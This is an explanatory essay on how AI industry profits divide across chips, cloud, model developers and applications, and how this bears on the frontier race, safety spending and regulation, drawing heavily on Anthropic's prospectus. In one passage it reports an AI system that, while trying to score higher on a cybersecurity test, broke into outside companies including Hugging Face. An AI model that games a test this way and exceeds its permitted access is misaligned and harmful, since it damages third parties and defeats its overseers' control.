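# How the division of AI profits affects the race between frontier developers, their safety work and regulation

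## The layers of the AI industry and who earns what

Companies that supply artificial intelligence form a chain. Nvidia and a few rivals design the chips that AI models run on. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing power. Model developers, or labs, use that power to train general-purpose models. Application firms build products on the models and sell these products to law firms, programmers, hospitals and the public. Each firm in the chain keeps part of what the final customer pays.

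How the money from AI is divided matters to more people than these firms' shareholders. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable models, which are the ones that worry safety researchers and governments. A developer that keeps a large share of the money can spend it on stronger models, safety work or both, while one that keeps little depends on whoever will invest. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, complained that experts on AI and national security had paid little attention to the matter. When those experts did consider commerce, they thought mostly about companies cutting corners to release a model first.

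Gertz and Kilcrease divide the industry into three layers: infrastructure (chips and data centres), models, and applications. These are enough to trace who earns what, though MIT Sloan Management Review's earlier *Who Profits the Most From Generative AI?* used five, counting data and fine-tuned models (general models trained further for a narrower job) separately.

### One purchase, four sellers

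Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a law firm pays $100 a month for a program that reviews contracts. The application firm that sells the program has not trained a model. It sends each contract to a developer's model and pays the developer $40. Running the model is called inference, and the developer does this on chips it rents from a cloud company for $20. Providing that computing costs the cloud company $12, of which $2 covers the building and electricity and $10 covers one month's share of the chips and other equipment it bought up front. For simplicity, assume all $10 goes to one chip maker, which pays a factory $3 to make the chips.

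| Firm | Receives | Pays out to serve the customer | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Model developer | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| Chip maker | $10 | $3 | $7 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. The four gross profits add up to $95, and the other $5 goes to builders, power companies and the chip factory. Chips and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and this is the only proportion here that is roughly real.

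These shares depend largely on who can replace whom. If the application firm finds a second model that reviews contracts equally well, it might push the developer's price down from $40 to $25. The developer's gross profit would then fall from $20 to $5, and the application firm's would rise to $75. Commoditization is the extreme case, in which models are so alike that buyers choose on price and sellers' margins shrink. Application firms do look for such replacements. According to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

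The developer can also sell directly to the law firm, in which case it collects the $100 and still pays $20 for computing. Anthropic did something similar when it entered contract review with Claude for Legal. Spellbook, an application firm already in that market, then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

The largest companies work in several layers. Google designs chips, rents them out and develops the Gemini models. It can offer those models through Search, Android and its office software, and its cloud business sells them alongside Anthropic's Claude. This makes Google a distribution owner too, meaning a company that controls how users reach AI. Anthropic has started to buy some chips itself for data centres that other companies operate, as Tully notes, and so takes over part of the cloud company's role.

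### Why gross profit matters more here than operating profit

The developer still has to pay for research, staff, sales and training runs (the computations that produce new models) out of its $20 before its owners earn anything. What remains is operating profit.

At a billion times the scale of the example, the developer takes in $40 billion, spends $20 billion serving customers and has $20 billion of gross profit. If it then spends $14 billion on training and research and $6 billion on everything else, its operating profit is zero, but its customers have paid for all $14 billion of training and research. Suppose a rival has the same customers and the same expenses but can charge only $25 billion. Its gross profit is $5 billion and it loses $15 billion, which investors have to cover.

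Operating profit is a poor guide to which of these situations a developer is in, because a developer can reduce it to zero or below by deciding to train a bigger model. Gross profit measures how much the developer could spend without raising outside money, which affects how fast it can move and how much safety work it can afford.

Customers move to new models quickly. According to Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 came from models released since April, in a discussion that 许 summarises in Chinese in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. A developer that stopped training and spent its gross profit on something else would probably not keep earning that profit for long. Part of the training bill is therefore, in effect, a cost of staying in business, and a cautious management could redirect only the rest. Outsiders can't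 readily tell how much that is.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of any independent developer. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). Revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Operating expenses rose faster over the quarter, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), turning an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

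That loss shows how little an operating profit or loss can mean. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) rented at short notice and at high prices, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge alone, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expenses also include the training of new models, so customers paid for very nearly everything Anthropic did that quarter, despite the recorded loss.

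Gross profit is harder to establish, because Anthropic reports the costs of serving customers and training models in a single line for compute and infrastructure. Tully puts that line at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra puts it at $9.86 billion for the third. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO* that the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute early in 2025. It earned $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third.

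Outside estimates of the gross margin, which is gross profit as a percentage of revenue, disagree widely:

- PitchBook (2026), a provider of investment data, put it at about 44% for the second quarter, before the prospectus came out.
- Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, relayed a figure of roughly 50% from projections that Anthropic had shown to investors.
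- SemiAnalysis arrived at 85% for inference, with the filing in hand. Its analysts also gave a separate "compute margin" of 41%, and 许 warns that neither figure can stand in for the other.

The filing makes the lowest estimate, PitchBook's 44% margin, look doubtful. On second-quarter revenue, that margin implies that serving customers cost about $6.5 billion, but Anthropic's entire compute spending, including training, was $5.6 billion. PitchBook's estimate could be right only if Anthropic had large serving costs outside compute. The accounts also give a rough lower limit for gross profit. If all third-quarter compute spending had gone to serving paying customers and none to training, Anthropic would still have kept 42% of its revenue, or $7.1 billion, before any other costs of service. If SemiAnalysis's 85% margin held for all of that quarter's revenue, gross profit would be about $14.4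 billion, so the public record leaves a range whose top is about twice its bottom.

OpenAI's position is even less clear. PitchBook reports that in June 2026 the company filed confidentially for its own share sale, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, writes that observers now expect the listing in 2027. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists the main figures from those accounts as revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Costs were therefore $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The figures do not include a gross margin that separates serving from training.

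Infrastructure companies' finances look quite different. The figures here come from quarterly reports of autumn 2025 and are a year older than Anthropic's, so they are a better guide to margins than to current size. Nvidia had revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to 26 October 2025, a gross margin of 73% and an operating profit of $36.0 billion. Amazon's cloud division earned an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33.0 billion, and Google's earned $3.6 billion on $15.2 billion. Neither Amazon nor Google publishes a gross margin for its cloud division, and both divisions' results mix AI with ordinary storage and databases, so the profit from renting out AI chips is unknown.

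The application layer has the largest gap in the data. Many of its firms are privately held and publish no accounts, and older software companies report AI sales inside larger totals. Dependable revenue and margin figures are missing for Cursor and Spellbook, the two application firms in the examples above.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
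| Nvidia | quarter to Oct 2025 | $57.0bn | 73% | $36.0bn profit | company report |
| Amazon's cloud | Jul–Sep 2025 | $33.0bn | not published | $11.4bn profit | company report |
| Google's cloud | Jul–Sep 2025 | $15.2bn | not published | $3.6bn profit | company report |
| Anthropic | Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0bn | between about 42% and 85% | $0.6bn loss | prospectus; margin estimated |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1bn | missing | $20.9bn loss | press reports |
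| Cursor, Spellbook | – | missing | missing | missing | – |

In 2025, chip makers generally made an operating profit and developers an operating loss, but this pattern is much less certain for 2026. Nvidia kept 73 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. Anthropic may now keep more than that, or a good deal less, but it then spends what it keeps on the next model.

### Counting cloud sales gross or net

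Developers' revenues are also hard to compare because sales through cloud companies can be recorded in two ways. Many customers buy a model through their cloud company, which bills them, keeps a share and passes the rest to the developer. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The developer can count the whole bill as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense (gross reporting), or count only what it receives (net reporting). American accounting rules permit both, depending on whether the developer or the cloud company is the main provider of the service.

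Patience described the difference in June 2026, before the prospectus appeared. When a customer spent $1 through a cloud partner, Anthropic counted the full dollar as revenue and recorded the partner's share as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI treated Microsoft as the main provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud and counted only its own share, about 20 cents.

The choice between gross and net reporting changes gross profit as well as revenue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps $20, and running the model costs the developer $30. Under gross reporting, the developer shows revenue of $100 and a gross profit of $70, then deducts the $20 as a selling cost. Under net reporting, it shows revenue of $80 and a gross profit of $50. Either way, it has $50 left for research and training. If partners kept a fifth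 of the bill on half of Anthropic's sales, a tenth of its reported revenue would never have been available for a training run or a safety team. The true shares depend on contracts between the companies, so the upper end of the range for Anthropic's gross profit is somewhat doubtful.

### The race, and four views of what profit does to it

The frontier race is the competition among developers to reach more capable models first. Its intensity is the extent to which developers put their resources into speed because rivals are doing so. Anthropic describes this pressure fairly openly in its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, examines the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and finds that the core of the business plan is using AI to improve AI, and that the company warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will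 not slow the frontier alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Rijo reports that Anthropic adds in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its own safety policy.

Safety capacity is the money, compute, staff and freedom to delay that a developer can give to making its models safe, though it may leave some or all of this unused. Gross profit adds fairly directly to money, compute and staff. It is less obvious whether it adds to the freedom to delay, since a company with high revenue can lose a lot by being late.

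People hold four views about how the division of profit affects AI development. The first is that profitable developers race faster and gain control, because customers' money buys larger training runs and better models bring in more customers. The second is that profit allows caution, because a developer with a comfortable margin can hold back a release or pay for testing that a struggling firm would skip. The third is that competition will leave developers with thin profits, making the frontier either slower, for lack of funds, or less safe, as firms save on whatever customers do not notice. The fourth is that developers' margins matter relatively little, because the owners of distribution, cloud and chips can set the terms on which any developer reaches computing power and customers.

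These views differ first on the factual question of whether customers or investors pay for the largest training runs. If investors pay, thin margins may do very little to slow the race. They also differ on how a bigger prize or fewer rivals changes the risks developers take, whether richer developers spend more on safety, and who along the chain has a reason to pay extra for a safer model. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to be more careful buyers than consumers. The views also differ on which firms regulators should focus on. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a single dominant provider at any layer could become too big to fail and weaken the government's leverage, but that a fragmented market would make it harder to control access to powerful models and to agree on safety practices.

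## The view that profitable developers race faster and gather control

On this view, a developer spends its revenue on compute, uses the compute to train a better model, and earns more revenue from that model to spend on the next one. A rival with less revenue trains with less compute and, unless something intervenes, falls further behind with each model. People who hold this view conclude that developers will race faster, because each has more to spend and more to lose by coming second. They also expect control of the most capable AI to concentrate in whichever company stays ahead.

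Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that customers respond quickly to model quality. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but grew by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', though some observers attribute it to the season. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth considerably. That would give developers a strong reason to hurry, and it would also mean that the leading company can lose ground quickly.

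### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

Whether the loop widens a lead depends on how much extra compute improves a developer's model and how strongly customers prefer the better model. In a toy calculation, let R be the leader's revenue divided by the follower's, and suppose that both spend the same share of revenue on training, so the leader trains with R times as much compute. Suppose this makes its model R^a times as good, on some scale that customers care about, and that a model Q times as good earns Q^b times as much revenue. After one turn of the loop, the revenue ratio is R^(ab).

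If the product ab is above 1, the lead grows. If ab is 1.5, a leader that starts with twice the follower's revenue has 2.8 times the follower's after one turn and 4.8 times after two. If ab is 0.5, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4 and then to 1.2.

Falling returns to compute lower a. So does quick imitation, since a follower that copies the leader's methods or outputs gets part of the improvement without paying for it. b is high where customers pay extra for the best model and can switch easily, and low where an older model is good enough. Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), which puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. Some of that growth probably came from customers finding more uses for AI, though, and the figure doesn't measure how many would pay more for Claude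 than for a slightly weaker rival.

The calculation leaves out the advantage that high fixed costs give the leader. A training run costs the same however many customers use the finished model. A $10 billion run takes 50% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion of sales, but 10% for one with $100 billion. By Huxiu's figures, Anthropic's total compute bill fell as a share of revenue as the company grew, from 1,056% in 2023 to 160% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, although it rose to 58% in the third quarter.

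Size is less of an advantage if most of a developer's costs come from inference, which grows with every customer. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but answering customers' requests cost Anthropic somewhere between 15% and 58% of its third-quarter revenue, based on the range of margins given earlier.

The loop can also run backwards, because developers order compute years ahead. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in payments that Anthropic has promised to make over the next eight to ten years, and Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of these contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A developer whose model fell behind would lose revenue but still owe the same payments.

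### The economic case for concentration, and the record since

The economic version of the argument goes back to Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), later revised as *Concentrating Intelligence*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other firms can adapt. Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training was expensive, with estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 above $100 million, but each further use was cheap. The same model could also plan holidays and check code, so its developer could enter many markets without training a separate model for each. Newcomers would struggle to get enough data, chips and experienced researchers. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers at the frontier and intense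 competition behind it, where computing power and skilled staff are easier to find.

Vipra and Korinek also argued that because AI had advanced in jumps, an established developer had a strong incentive to make the next jump itself and bring it to market quickly. They pointed to Google, which had long published its AI research freely but, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, began to hold papers back until it had turned the work into products.

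Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues added in *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023) that concentration could occur even if returns to compute did not stay high forever. Nobody knew where those returns would flatten out, and only a few companies could afford the expensive gamble of finding out. The uncertainty could keep others away even if the returns had already begun to fall. They also described a feedback loop in which more users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. This works only if the model learns from its users and improves fast enough for them to notice. Hopkins and colleagues doubted that developers' updates, then a few weeks apart, were frequent enough.

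Later events support only part of this. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as leading makers of the most capable models, with OpenAI clearly first in the market. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. It added that Anthropic's lead could be brief because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. The number of prominent frontier developers had therefore grown from three to at least four, and the leader had changed.

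The forecast that a small group would lead has therefore held up well, but the stronger claim that the leader pulls away has not. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, as Lorica notes, and its compute bill was more than ten times that. It could hardly have caught up on revenue alone. Investors broke the loop by paying for its compute, which the toy calculation does not allow for.

They may find this harder to repeat. Recursive Superintelligence, a new company that aims to build self-improving AI, raised $650 million, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. That would have paid for about six days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

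### AI that does AI research

The argument that the leading developer will keep extending its lead is stronger if AI can do the work of AI researchers. At present, a better model helps its developer partly by bringing in revenue from selling access, which buys compute for the next model. A model that designs experiments and writes training code helps build its successor directly. It also eases the shortage of researchers, because a developer can spend money on running more copies of the model instead of hiring.

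In the toy calculation, suppose the leader's model is Q times as good and this direct help improves its next model by a further factor of Q^c. The lead then grows whenever ab + c is above 1. If ab is 0.8, the lead shrinks without this help but grows if c is 0.3. Vipra and Korinek anticipated something similar. They wrote that if models could improve themselves even a little, progress would be rapid and sustained, and only incumbents that invested still more would keep a lasting advantage.

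Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress towards this point. Staff wrote code by hand until 2023 and then copied snippets from chatbots. AI agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a future stage called "closing the loop", for which Anthropic gives no date, agents would build and train the models themselves. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (yohasebe, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. That share probably overstates how much of the research AI was doing, because judging which questions are worth pursuing was still among the hardest parts for AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

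Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of Anthropic's business plan. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, had already read the company's public account of "closing the loop" in much the same way. "Core business plan" is Mowshowitz's summary, and the passages journalists have quoted from the prospectus are more guarded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as writing that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Mills reports that the company also acknowledges in the prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence.

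These sentences come from the section on risks, where a company lists what might go wrong, rather than from a statement of strategy. But Mowshowitz's reading seems fair, because a company that needs the best model and already uses its models to build the next ones has an obvious commercial reason to automate more of that work.

Anthropic's rivals have the same reason. The Information reports that OpenAI sponsored a conference on self-improving AI in San Francisco in 2026, and that researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. If several developers automate their research at about the same pace, AI advances faster and their relative positions barely change. Self-improvement is therefore better evidence for a faster race than for control by one company. It would give one developer control only if that developer automated its research well before the others, or kept a much stronger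 model for its own use.

### Who holds the votes

If a developer pulled far ahead of its rivals, its voting rules would determine who controlled the result. Anthropic separates votes from profits to an unusual degree. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original prospectus, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | investors, including the public | one per share | yes |
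| N | mainly strategic business partners | none, unless the law requires them | yes |
| F | a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | none |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | none |

Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still lose any general vote that the founders opposed. The founders' single Class F share also carries 50.1% of the votes for the minority of directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. Anthropic set up the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help balance profit against its public mission. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against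 its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

On paper, the trust could replace most of the board against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz doubts that it has final authority, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but to Mowshowitz they look like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

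OpenAI achieved a similar result with a different structure. According to Vipra and Korinek, in 2023 a nonprofit owned most of the company, investors could take profits only up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. Board members with a financial stake had to be a minority and could not vote on certain important decisions. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the profit cap and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit appoints its directors. The nonprofit has formal control at OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's founders have a guaranteed majority on general matters.

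Formal control also has limits. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reversed the decision within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. If a developer's value lies largely in its researchers, whoever holds the votes needs their cooperation. AI that could replace those researchers would weaken this constraint and give the people who hold the votes more power than they have today.

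### Whether rivals keep one another in check

One objection is that several profitable developers are not a monopoly. A customer who dislikes one developer's prices or conduct can go to another, as Spellbook did when Anthropic entered its market. The lead has changed hands since 2023, which suggests that no company's position is secure. Several profitable developers might also check one another better than one rich company among struggling ones, because each could afford to match a rival's advance.

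At least for now, this is a good reply to the fear that one company will gain control. It is a much weaker reply to the worry about speed, since developers check one another by trying to build the better model. Anthropic has said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). A single developer that slowed down would lose customers to the others, so the competition that limits each company's power also discourages slowing down.

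People who still worry about control can answer that the check lasts only while leads stay small. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its own development until afterwards. Customers, rivals and governments would probably find out even later. The warning does not show that a large lead is likely, but it is a reason not to rely on competitors noticing one in time.

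The two halves of this view are in some tension, because a developer far ahead of its rivals has more power but less reason to hurry than one in a close race. Vipra and Korinek thought that concentration might make developers take more account of the dangers they create, since competition pushes them to release products sooner and invest less in safety. Racing and concentrated power could still come one after the other. If a close race ended with one developer's self-improving AI pulling ahead, that developer would hold the most power just after the period when it had been under the most pressure to cut corners.

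## The view that profitable developers can afford caution

The second view is that a developer with secure income and a lead over its rivals can delay a model, restrict who uses it or turn customers away, and survive the lost revenue. A developer that badly needs revenue has a reason to release its model early. People who hold this view usually add that a cautious developer has to compete at the frontier, because rivals and lawmakers take little notice of a company whose models have fallen behind.

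Anthropic is the main defender of this view and the main test case for it. It makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that income gives a developer room to delay, that a lead over rivals does too, and that a cautious leader changes what its rivals do.

### From a research argument to an argument about influence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) justified building frontier models on scientific grounds, not by the income they would bring. It argued that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, such as having models debate one another, worked only on large models. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers needed to train models and examine their inner workings. Anthropic admitted that such research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It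 had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In his notes on the statement, Andy Matuschak objects that it ignores incentives. He writes that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist or why other labs would take up its safety work.

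Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers the point about other labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is workable and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He also concedes a "real tension" between the greater influence a leading company has over the others and the way its lead speeds up the whole field. On incentives, he points to Anthropic's record of giving up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission.

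Mowshowitz finds, however, that the October prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company is unlikely to promise to forgo revenue in a document written to sell shares, so the prospectus's tone is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would act.

### What income buys and what a lead buys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a finished model would add $1 billion a month to a developer's gross profit, and that a rival with a better model would take away $3 billion a month. A developer with a three-month lead that waits two months to release its model gives up $2 billion. If it waits five months, it gives up $5 billion and loses another $6 billion in the two months after the rival overtakes it. A developer with no lead loses $8 billion by waiting two months.

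A developer's lead therefore determines how much it loses by delaying, and its income and savings determine whether it can bear that loss. Waiting also uses up the lead, while income keeps coming in every quarter. A developer three months ahead can't take a three-month delay twice unless it pulls ahead again in between.

Anthropic could bear a large loss. Mowshowitz estimates that it had raised $141 billion by October and had $131 billion left, enough to cover roughly two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate without any revenue. Its compute contracts would shorten that period. The $530 billion that Huxiu counted comes to between $53 billion and $66 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending of about $39 billion at an annual rate. Most of Anthropic's cash came from investors, which supports the claim that money makes delay affordable but shows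 that the money need not be profit.

Developers without profits have held back too. When Anthropic kept the first Claude from the public in 2022, it had hardly any revenue. OpenAI, which made a huge loss in 2025, paused training its models in 2026 after an AI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause. This case shows only that a loss-making developer can stop in an emergency, not that it would choose to wait without one.

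### Claude Mythos and four months of waiting

The best example in support of this view is Claude Mythos. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Amodei later said that Anthropic had had models of this class since February. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards ready and made them generally available. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei thought the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

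This fits well with the claim about leads, since Anthropic used part of its lead to wait. How much revenue it lost by waiting is less clear. Its sales more than doubled in the second quarter, even though ordinary customers could not use Mythos for most of that time. Sales might have grown faster if Mythos had been available.

Anthropic may also have had mixed motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine safety decisions Amodei has listed, including this one, came at substantial cost, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them. A shortage of compute could have been one such consideration. Anthropic was paying high prices for extra computing by the third quarter, and it might have struggled to serve a demanding new model to everyone in the spring. If that guess is right, the delay cost less than it seems.

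By October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But the partners had several months before then to find and repair weaknesses. Such a head start may be about as much as one developer's restraint can achieve when others are close behind.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic also turned down a customer, the Pentagon, after it refused to promise in writing that the American military would not use Claude for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) puts the lost contract at $200 million and Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the contract was worth about 2% of a year's sales. Income probably did help here, since a developer that depended on defence work could hardly have refused.

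The dispute cost Anthropic more than the contract. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of customers delaying purchases, abandoning them or demanding extra contractual protection. Its sales kept growing quickly through the spring and summer, so it could evidently bear the losses, whatever their size.

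The refusal had much less effect on what the military could do with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on a single provider. Anthropic's rivals gained business from the Pentagon, although Anthropic had kept its model out of uses it objected to.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

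In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. At the time, investors valued the company at about $4 billion. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

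Anthropic's reversal counts against the claim that income gives developers room to delay, since it made the promise when it had little money and withdrew it when it had a great deal. One explanation is that the promise required no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was near the point at which it would apply. Another is that a pause became more expensive as the company grew, because it had more revenue to lose to rivals. Either way, what a developer gives up by holding back can grow as fast as its income.

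Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had also complained that a second Anthropic policy, its "frontier compliance framework", has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Internal use could pose the greatest danger if AI begins to do most AI research.

Since then Anthropic has called for a way to slow all developers together. In June it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on each company and country not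 to slow down alone. This position is reasonable, but it is at odds with much of the view that profit lets developers be cautious. If one of the richest developers can't slow down by itself, profit doesn't give it the freedom that would matter most.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Parekh describes a second measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. For this measure at least, Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as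 long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

### Whether rivals follow a cautious leader

Amodei's story about recruits is the most direct evidence that rivals copy Anthropic, but he is an interested party and does not name the companies or the practices. It is easier to check the case of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits Amodei's account, though the government may have had its own reasons.

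When Amodei first called for slower development in September, his rivals Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed the idea, as Huxiu notes. Endorsing it did not commit them to anything. However, OpenAI said it would not list its shares in 2026, and Altman gave unfinished safety work as a reason, while Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

A leading company's influence over law does not always favour caution either. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. According to Mowshowitz, it was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden a good deal of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. In the November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further.

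Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects on more basic grounds that by racing towards superintelligence while setting an example on safety, Anthropic encourages rivals to do both. This does more harm than good if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei also grants that his strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence from being first outweighs the extra speed it causes, and nobody has measured either.

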